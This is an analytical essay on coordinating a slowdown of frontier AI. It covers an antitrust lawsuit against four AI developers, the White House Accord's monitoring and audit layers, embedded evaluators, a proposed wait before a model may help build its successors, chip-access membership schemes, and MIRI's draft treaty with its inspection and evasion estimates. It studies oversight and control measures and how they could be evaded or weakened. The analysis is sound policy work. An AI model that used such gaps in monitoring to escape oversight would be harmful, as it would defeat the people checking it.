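Those reasons might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the court rejected this as a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the law. Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the risks fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. But he doubts a company's lawyers would want to test this, since a company that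 loses can owe three times the damages.

Each company remains free to slow down on its own, because the law forbids only the agreement. Rivals are more likely to keep to a pause if they have made firm commitments, must notify each other of dangerous results, accept inspections and face penalties for leaving. But all of these features also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

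Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI, which now appears in court as SpaceXAI. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, making subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order against the agreement, and hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

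The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. A day later Chris Lehane, who heads policy at OpenAI, acknowledged that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

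According to Tom's Hardware, their complaint is that the plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer says that AI could kill everyone if private deals between profit-making companies control its safety.

Musk's three-word reply falls well short of a promise to do less, and subscribers seeking damages must show a loss. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which does not look like holding back. Lehane's remark probably helps the plaintiffs more, since it suggests that there were private discussions, and they could ask the court to make the companies disclose what was said.

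SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and move its dispute to arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge has since refused to let the company split off (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not decide whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

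The case has made joining less attractive, whatever its outcome. Amodei's company and three others whose leaders welcomed his proposal now have to defend themselves, while Meta, whose chief executive rejected industry-wide coordination, is not a defendant.

### What companies can already do together

American antitrust law leaves some room for competitors to cooperate. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that register a joint research project can have it judged under the rule of reason, and they owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this partial protection. The act is meant for joint research, so it is poorly suited to an agreement to slow research down.

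In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. AI companies could probably rely on similar reasoning when they warn each other about a flaw in a model or an attempted theft, as members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to do.

Current and former officials have been sceptical about an exemption from antitrust law. Mondaq quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use both to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the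 division, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

Developers can probably share warnings and test models together without an antitrust exemption, but neither slows development. According to Mondaq's analysis, discussions of release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation are much closer to what the law forbids, so a pacing agreement would still be risky to sign without an exemption.

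The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a proposed collaboration. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead urged both agencies to say that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. But guidance only governs how the agencies use their own powers, so it can't prevent subscribers from suing, though a court may find it persuasive. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at specified danger levels, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

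### An earlier design for a joint pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed a more precise scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers are notified so they can pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger and add safeguards, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

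A joint pause reduces a developer's incentive to choose easy tests, because if its model fails, its closest rivals must stop too, whereas a developer that stopped alone would fall behind. However, those rivals have an incentive to argue that their own models are not similar enough to the failed one for the pause to apply.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which Felstead's analysis suggests carry very different legal risks:

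| Version | Why a developer pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | It decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Joint agreement | It has promised its rivals | High, with possible per se illegality |
| Shared auditor | It has a contract with an auditor that tests every member's models | Lower, but one company's failed test still holds back another's products |
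| Legal duty | A law requires it | Largely removed |

Public pressure is legally safe but gives a developer little reason to expect that others will stop. Felstead cites a 2023 open letter that asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. A shared auditor may be the best option without new legislation, since each company would sign a contract only with the auditor. But a court could still treat the separate contracts as one agreement.

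In June 2026, three months before Amodei's essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Unlike its old promise to pause, this statement depended on what rivals did, and it expressed an expectation, which is weaker than a commitment. Anthropic also acknowledged that a credible pause needs rules for when it starts, when it ends and who decides, and nobody had agreed on any.

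### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that covers frontier AI in general despite its title. The company signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

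The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* sets out:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats. The controls must also keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
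3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The Accord has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor quoted in Nautilus, found it "deeply unimpressive" because companies can define safety for themselves and face no stated consequences for a breach. Other critics noted that it does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". They also noted that it never mentions pacing, which several signatories had supported less than three weeks earlier.

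The Accord was probably easier to sign because it doesn't address the pace of development. Each company promises to supervise its own models, so Zuckerberg could sign without accepting the coordination he had rejected. The Accord also avoids most of the antitrust problem, since a company that hires an auditor has not agreed to produce less. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. The law firm also notes that the Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these measures into law.

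The companies that joined got presidential approval and perhaps some protection from stricter rules, while those that stayed out lost nothing. By Barrett's reasoning, wide participation on these terms is weak evidence that the companies would accept an agreement that required sacrifices.

On 3 December, government officials met representatives of the six companies and set deadlines (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but they set no common safety level. A company could meet them all with weak standards and an undemanding auditor.

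### Could a broken pledge count as deception?

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company uses it to mislead people. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and has done so against companies that broke their published privacy promises. It generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions.

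If a company announced that an independent auditor was monitoring its models when it had not hired one, that would be a fairly clear false statement, and a business customer might well have relied on it. A claim to have "robust" controls would be much harder to challenge, because nobody has agreed on what "robust" means. A company that missed a deadline but openly admitted it might not have deceived anyone.

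Investors might also have a claim if false safety statements affected a company's share price, though American courts often dismiss cases over vague corporate optimism. Using either route to enforce the Accord would probably be new. Enforcement would also depend on who was willing to bring a case, and Ferguson now both chairs the FTC and helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. State attorneys general could act under their own consumer laws. But all of these cases would have to show that a company misled people, and a company can avoid that risk by promising less.

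### Embedded evaluators in practice

By late November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. If the evaluators can see how a company trains its models, they could supply the verification that earlier pledges lacked. A company can also hire them without an agreement with its competitors, so this part of Amodei's plan carries the least antitrust risk.

Evaluators have so far received less access than was promised. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that companies are letting them in but not treating them fully like employees, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property and find the arrangement expensive and inconvenient. The INF Treaty's inspectors at Votkinsk had a simpler task, because they could measure a missile without learning how to build one. An evaluator who watches a frontier model being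 trained may learn much that a rival would pay for.

Karpf doubts that even full access would be enough. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so poorly paid evaluators would probably apply to work there, while well-paid ones might depend on money from people with a stake in the company. Amodei gives the evaluation group METR as an example, but Karpf cites a critic of the group who says Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

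Insurers, company boards and a regulator can all act on the findings of INPO, the nuclear industry's private inspection body, which gives it more influence. Evaluators embedded in an AI company would be more useful to a pacing agreement if they could report a broken promise to outsiders without the company's permission. Otherwise, rivals would have to trust the company to disclose its own violations.

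### Amodei's second essay and the proposed speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei called for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block a model that testers found unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

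The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors. A qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the cycle of models developing new models from speeding up out of control and give people time to study each one.

If a developer had to wait 90 days before using each new model to build the next, it could complete at most four rounds a year, however quickly its automated researchers worked. A 60-day wait would allow about six. Research could continue with older models during the wait, so progress wouldn't stop. A developer might try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none large enough to count as a new model, so the law would need a definition that covers them.

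Anthropic has adopted a milder version for itself. A newly trained model that advances the frontier may not work on future models for 14 days, except on safety research. This would still allow about 26 rounds a year, so the rule is more useful as a demonstration than as a way to slow development. The company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. Amodei says no particular incident prompted the training delay, and Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

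He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic is giving up a real part of its lead. Google's autumn releases suggest that at least one rival did not slow its launches, although Google may have trained those models before September.

Amodei hopes that competition for staff will spread good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practice influenced them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This incentive to participate needs no government and may work for practices that require little sacrifice, but it seems less likely to persuade a company to delay its most important product. thezvi also suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's safety practices to fit in, which would make the practices look more important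 to recruitment than they are.

A legal limit on the speed of frontier development would bind companies that never volunteered, so at least within the United States it would not depend on such incentives. It would also remove most of the antitrust risk. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes letting companies use compliance as a defence when their products cause harm.

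### Self-interest, market protection and half measures

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but says that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they hindered it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Brivael Le Pogam, cofounder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating developers that have many lawyers would let them write the rules and shut others out. According to Freedom Bunker, he also objects that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who could stop it.

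This criticism fits some of the proposals better than others. Audits and risk assessments cost a small developer a larger share of its budget, so they could well protect established companies. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would have the opposite effect, because it would delay the leaders while developers behind them kept catching up. If Congress passed the speed limit in that form, Anthropic would be among the companies it restricted most.

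Other critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Casar responded to the second essay by repeating that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal. thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts they would be enforced effectively. He expects a company could meet a requirement for risk reports without being candid, and says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law while keeping a separate policy.

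He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Amodei objects to a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but that objection would no longer apply if they had verifiably stopped too. He also objects because AI has great benefits and he believes developers can build it safely. If those reasons are enough to rule out a full halt, Anthropic might refuse to join one even if all its rivals did.

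## Proposals to reserve advanced chips for members

A speed limit on AI development in American law would not bind developers in other countries. Their governments would need a reason to impose the same limit, and researchers most often propose rewarding them with access to AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large models. Only members of an agreement could keep buying the best chips.

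### Who makes the chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that frontier training needs thousands of these scarce chips, and that new generations replace old ones too quickly for a country to stay at the frontier by stockpiling. Restricting the chips would hardly affect ordinary electronics, since Belfield and his co-authors estimate that only roughly one in 400,000 chips is of this kind.

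A few companies dominate each of the main steps in making an AI chip:

| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia dominates the market. Its main rivals, such as AMD and Google, are also American |
| Lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML of the Netherlands has the whole market for the most advanced type |
| Fabrication | TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips |
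| High-speed memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States have nearly the whole market |

Japan supplies other essential materials and equipment. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps in the chip supply chain, whereas each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An agreement could therefore start with five governments, all friendly to Washington. But if one of the five kept selling to outsiders, the restriction would be much weaker.

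### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would audit governments and leave each one to supervise its own companies. The idea comes from aviation, where a United Nations agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines. The American regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the agency's standards.

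To earn a certificate, a government might have to license large AI models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The suggested threshold for a model is 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations in training, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 needed, though regulators would be expected to adjust it. Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers. Members would refuse products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips.

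In the ten-actor model, members were tempted to drop a penalty that cost them sales. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could refuse to certify a state until it had written the trade restrictions into its own law. To exempt an outsider, a member would then have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, says that states would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, whereas they usually have to act together to enforce them, and that the scheme doesn't require a treaty.

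The proposal acknowledges that if a major market left, others might follow. It excludes AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. This exclusion makes the proposal easier for governments to accept, but a military laboratory could also lose control of a system.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement copies the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in linking trade to inspections. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier development and check whether states met them. Members would not sell large quantities of advanced chips to a state that failed to meet the safeguards, though it could regain access by complying.

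He would build the agreement in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identifier, and a registry records every transfer. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Every holder of a chip becomes responsible for it until the next holder takes over, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips. One would reveal a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal, and another would stop a chip that lacked regular approval from abroad.
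4. Members withhold chips from states outside the agency.

Belfield would like every state with frontier developers to belong to the agency, but thinks a group of American allies without China is more likely. Such a group could stop a third country from becoming a haven for unregulated training, but could do much less about Chinese developers, whom existing export controls already target.

### An invented state decides

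Calder, an invented country of 30 million people, has one AI developer and two data centres with several thousand advanced chips each. Its companies export software and medical scanners that use AI. It makes no chips and has no AI regulator. The two designs would offer and require different things:

| | Jurisdictional certification | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What Calder gains | Access to members' markets, and to their chips if they restrict exports | Continued purchases of advanced chips, and possibly help with skills and infrastructure |
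| What it pays | A licensing system, and lost trade with uncertified states | A licensing system, a chip registry and stronger security |
| What it must open | Its laws and its regulator's work | Chip records and, in time, the data centres themselves |

Under Calder's certification proposal, a developer would deal mainly with its own government, which should reduce its fear of losing trade secrets. Belfield's proposed agency would monitor companies and facilities directly. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a chip-accounting treaty that might require states to declare details including the location, specifications and identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. States would also have to keep data-centre chips at approved kinds of site, except for limited periods in transit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial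 Superintelligence* would go further by moving chips into a small number of monitored facilities.

Calder would also need a law that identifies the most powerful models, which few middle powers have. Of the twenty jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), only the European Union and South Korea have both a definition and a numerical threshold.

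Suppose certification would cost Calder $100 million a year, and its AI exports earn $400 million in profit. If the founding members buy a fifth of those exports, Calder loses only $80 million by staying out, so it doesn't join. Once members buy more than a quarter, joining costs less than staying out. Each new member makes that more likely, as in the ten-actor model.

The chip agreement would cost Calder more, say $110 million a year, because of the registry and inspections. But it needs only the five supplier governments as members to put pressure on Calder, which then can't buy new chips without joining. If Calder's data centres bring in $250 million a year and lose a fifth of that for each year their chips age, staying out costs $50 million in the first year, $100 million in the second and $150 million in the third. Joining is better in the long run, but a government that faces an election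 in two years might wait.

Neither calculation includes safety, since Calder could mostly free-ride on other countries' restraint.

### Will chips stay scarce enough?

China is trying to make chips that could replace Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported in December 2025 that Huawei's Ascend 910C was still less powerful but increasingly good enough for commercial use. Belfield thought in 2024 that a fully Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away, because the existing one had taken decades and trillions of dollars to build.

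China could weaken the incentive to join without catching up completely. If Chinese chips replaced half of the income that Calder's data centres would lose, the cost of staying out would be $25 million in the first year and wouldn't exceed the $110 million cost of joining until the fifth. Withholding chips also gives outsiders a stronger reason to develop their own. According to Tom's Hardware, American officials came to think that selling China some older chips might slow its push for independence.

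More efficient training would cause a different problem. Suppose a dangerous model takes 8,000 chips to train today and the number halves every year. In three years it would take 1,000 chips, the suggested threshold for licensing a data centre, and in four years only 500. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would have many more sites to watch.

Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or ways to spread training across many sites, made huge concentrations of chips unnecessary. He assumes that the largest training runs will keep growing, so a company without new chips will fall behind. That is a good reason to expect chips to keep attracting members, but it is less reassuring about extinction risk, which depends on what a model can do, whether or not a rival has a better one. Access to chips could therefore still persuade states to join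 even after outsiders can train dangerous models without it.

A developer can also rent chips in another country. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes checks on where chips are, who uses them and what they are used for. Location checks don't detect renting, because the chips stay where they are supposed to be. Trager and colleagues would address this by forbidding licensed data centres to serve unlicensed developers, and Belfield would do so by having data centres report large computing jobs.

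The United States adopted a version of this answer in November 2026. It had previously told companies that providing computing power did not count as an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or any other country under an American arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

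The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre, if the centre later starts renting them to such customers (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that already serve these customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule closes much of the gap on paper, but it may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department had supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

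### What American policy offers a prospective member

American policy on selling chips to China changed several times within a year. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its older H200 chips, with the American government taking 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department began considering applications case by case in January (Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*, 2026). By May it had approved sales of 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD, about a quarter of what the companies had asked to sell (Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). It is unclear how many reached China (Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026).

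Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these older chips to China in its third quarter, but announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Washington never approved sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the older chips needed no further restrictions. Many in Congress disagree, and Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, expect the approvals to strengthen calls for a tougher policy.

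China's own policy also limits what the United States can offer. At the start of 2026, Chinese officials reportedly told some companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances and encouraged them to buy Chinese chips. A government that wants its companies to stop depending on American chips may not see access to them as much of a reward.

None of the reported reasons for these American decisions concerned how safely Chinese companies develop AI. Safety doesn't seem to have decided how the United States treats other countries either. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Singapore is on the list even though it belongs to the international network of government AI safety institutes. Katten's *Commerce Department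 Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

An earlier American rule came closer to a membership system. In January 2025 the Biden administration let 18 allies and partners buy advanced chips without individual licences and set caps for many other countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The administration favoured countries it trusted and did not require them to regulate their AI developers to a common standard. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

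Given this record, Calder has two reasons to hesitate. First, it isn't on the new list, so it can already buy chips for its own companies without joining. Second, to make chips a reason to join, the United States would have to threaten to cut off a friendly country, and American companies would object to losing its business.

Calder might also doubt that joining would guarantee its supply of chips. Trager and colleagues say that certification would probably be necessary for buying restricted technology but not sufficient, because current export controls also depend on other considerations. Once its old chips are obsolete, Calder would pay $110 million a year for membership to protect $250 million in income, so joining would be worthwhile only if it thought its chance of getting the chips was above 44%.

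Belfield replies that export controls already exist and have support from both American parties, so the realistic comparison is with those controls rather than with free trade. The controls he was describing shut China out, whereas his agreement would let a country regain access by meeting known conditions. This argument is more persuasive for countries that already face restrictions, such as Malaysia, than for Calder.

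The conditions would have to bind the sellers as well. A joint promise from the five supplier governments would be harder to withdraw than an American licence, but the other four could not keep it without the United States. Jones Day notes that the November rule covers foreign-made products containing any amount of restricted American components, so Washington could block many sales that the other governments had approved.

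## A proposed agreement among states to halt superintelligence

Belfield's chip agreement could start without China, but a much stricter proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, would need China from the start. It would stop every country from developing more capable general-purpose AI until people know how to do so safely, which might take decades. Aaron Scher and three colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published the draft treaty in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

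### What members would have to stop

Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so the draft limits the computing that goes into training it, counted in arithmetic operations:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval or monitoring |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
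| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars |

The ban on further training of an existing model would start at 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about three times as many operations as the upper limit, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit. People could keep using those models, many of which anyone can download.

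Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors might install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared jobs to check the declarations. If they could not tell whether a facility was obeying the rules, it would have to switch off its AI chips.

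Members would also have to restrict research on more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips, so that advances did not undermine these limits. Members could not fund, publish or teach anything in the prohibited category. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

Scher and his colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so governments could interview many of them and track where they work. They cite as a precedent an international centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. They acknowledge that American courts have never settled whether the government may automatically classify nuclear information that private citizens produce. A ban on publishing AI research would probably face a similar challenge.

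### Two founders with a veto each

An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Every positive decision would need approval from both countries, and either could overrule the technical body that does the daily work. Other powerful states might join the council later.

A member that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection. If the council agreed unanimously, the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. It would have a say in choosing the inspectors.

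The United States could therefore veto an inspection of an American site, and China could veto an inspection of a Chinese one. MIRI's team modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. MIRI's version is weaker for inspections between the two founders, which is where they most need it.

Other parts of the draft partly make up for a founder's power to veto inspections. The technical body would give both founders all its data, and each would keep using its own satellites and spies. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and contracts that forbid employees to report violations would be void. A veto would also give the other founder good reason to suspect the one that used it.

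### What a state gains by joining, and what it loses by staying out

An ordinary member could own large numbers of AI chips, buy more with a presumption of approval, and run existing AI services under supervision. It would pay nothing towards the central budget, which the council's members would cover, but it would have to fund its own enforcement agency and would have no vote on the council.

Outsiders could expect members to refuse them AI chips and the machines that make them. The restriction goes much further than Belfield's. Members would also need the technical body's permission to sell an outsider any chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology. Manufacturers have used 28-nanometre technology since about 2011, and the processors in modern phones and laptops are made with it or its successors. The body might usually give permission, but an outsider could not count on that. The ozone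 treaty similarly threatened trade in refrigerators as well as CFCs.

Those outside the agreement could still rent monitored computing in member countries, although members could withdraw that access too. For reluctant states, MIRI's team also mentions visa bans and economic sanctions, which could include refusing their exports.

If a non-member moved towards superintelligence, members could take what the draft calls "protective actions". These would normally begin with diplomacy and sanctions but could escalate to disrupting the project, possibly by disabling its hardware. Members that broke the rules could face the same actions. A separate dispute procedure, meant to prevent unnecessary action, gives an accused member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself.

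A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice, three times as long as in the hypothetical agreement between NATO and China. But only members would be allowed to run large groups of AI chips, so a country that left would have to shut down its clusters or risk protective actions. This would reduce the danger that a country will join, collect chips and leave with them. It would also make the right to leave of little use to a country that wants to build stronger AI.

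### Can an agreement act against outsiders and still be voluntary?

The agreement is arguably voluntary, because no state has to sign. A country that stays out and does not build advanced AI loses only access to goods that belong to others, who are free to choose their customers. If members use force, they can call it self-defence, because a government that stops its neighbour from building something that could kill everyone is protecting its own citizens, whether or not a treaty exists.

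The ban can also be seen as involuntary, because it would apply to countries that never accepted it. Under general treaty law, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. Yet the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. If a country outside the agreement trained a large model for medical research, on chips it had made itself, it might have to prove to governments already preparing to act that it was not trying to build superintelligence. By joining, it would at least get supervised computing and a way to settle disputes.

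The first answer is more convincing for the chip restrictions, because a state that refuses to sell its own goods is offering an incentive to join. The second is more convincing for protective actions, because disabling someone else's hardware is coercion, even with an excellent reason. Under this draft, states could decline to join, but the ban on superintelligence would still apply to them.

MIRI's team would probably accept that description. They write that one outsider creating one superintelligence would be "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". Members that believed this would have their own reasons to carry out the threat, so it would be more credible than a tariff that costs them money. It would be less credible against a nuclear-armed outsider, because attacking its data centres could start a nuclear war. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary would see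 the threat as aggression.

### Would an outsider simply race ahead?

Scher and his colleagues accept much of this objection. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else might catch up in a couple of years if the two countries paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere. But they argue that the two countries have enough influence to bring in nearly every other state. The few that refused would have trouble getting chips, foreign intelligence services would watch them, and member states could stop any project they found.

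Large computing sites are easier to detect than small ones. A site with 100,000 H100 chips uses so much power that it is hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. The team is unsure whether they could find one with 1,000, and expects sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The 1,000 H100 chips for a hidden site would cost a government about $31 million. At the speed MIRI's team assumes, the site would pass the banned level of training in about 12 days. In a year it could do about 30 times that level, which is more training than GPT-4 needed. With the methods of 2025 that would not produce a superintelligence, so the halt depends on how fast the methods improve.

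The team uses an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. If a dangerous model would take 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, developers could train one within the 10<sup>24</sup> limit after a little more than four years at that rate. If the research ban slowed efficiency gains to 50% a year, it would take about 11 years, and at 20% a year about 25. A halt lasting decades therefore requires the ban to stop nearly all progress, including in secret laboratories, unless members keep lowering the limit.

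The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, MIRI's team did not think running existing models could do much to advance AI research. A year later, Amodei warned that AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its successors. If he is right, inspectors would also have to control what people do with existing models, which the team expects to require more invasive measures.

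### Would the founders keep their word?

The United States and China would have the chips, the researchers and a veto over inspections, so either could cheat more easily than anyone else. MIRI's team thinks neither has a real incentive to cheat, because both would lose a race to superintelligence. Whether a government shares that view depends on how likely it thinks disaster is.

Suppose that a halt is worth 0 to each founder, being first to a superintelligence that people can control is worth 1, letting the rival be first is worth −5, and extinction is worth −10. If both race, each project separately risks causing extinction, and if humanity survives, each founder is equally likely to have been first.

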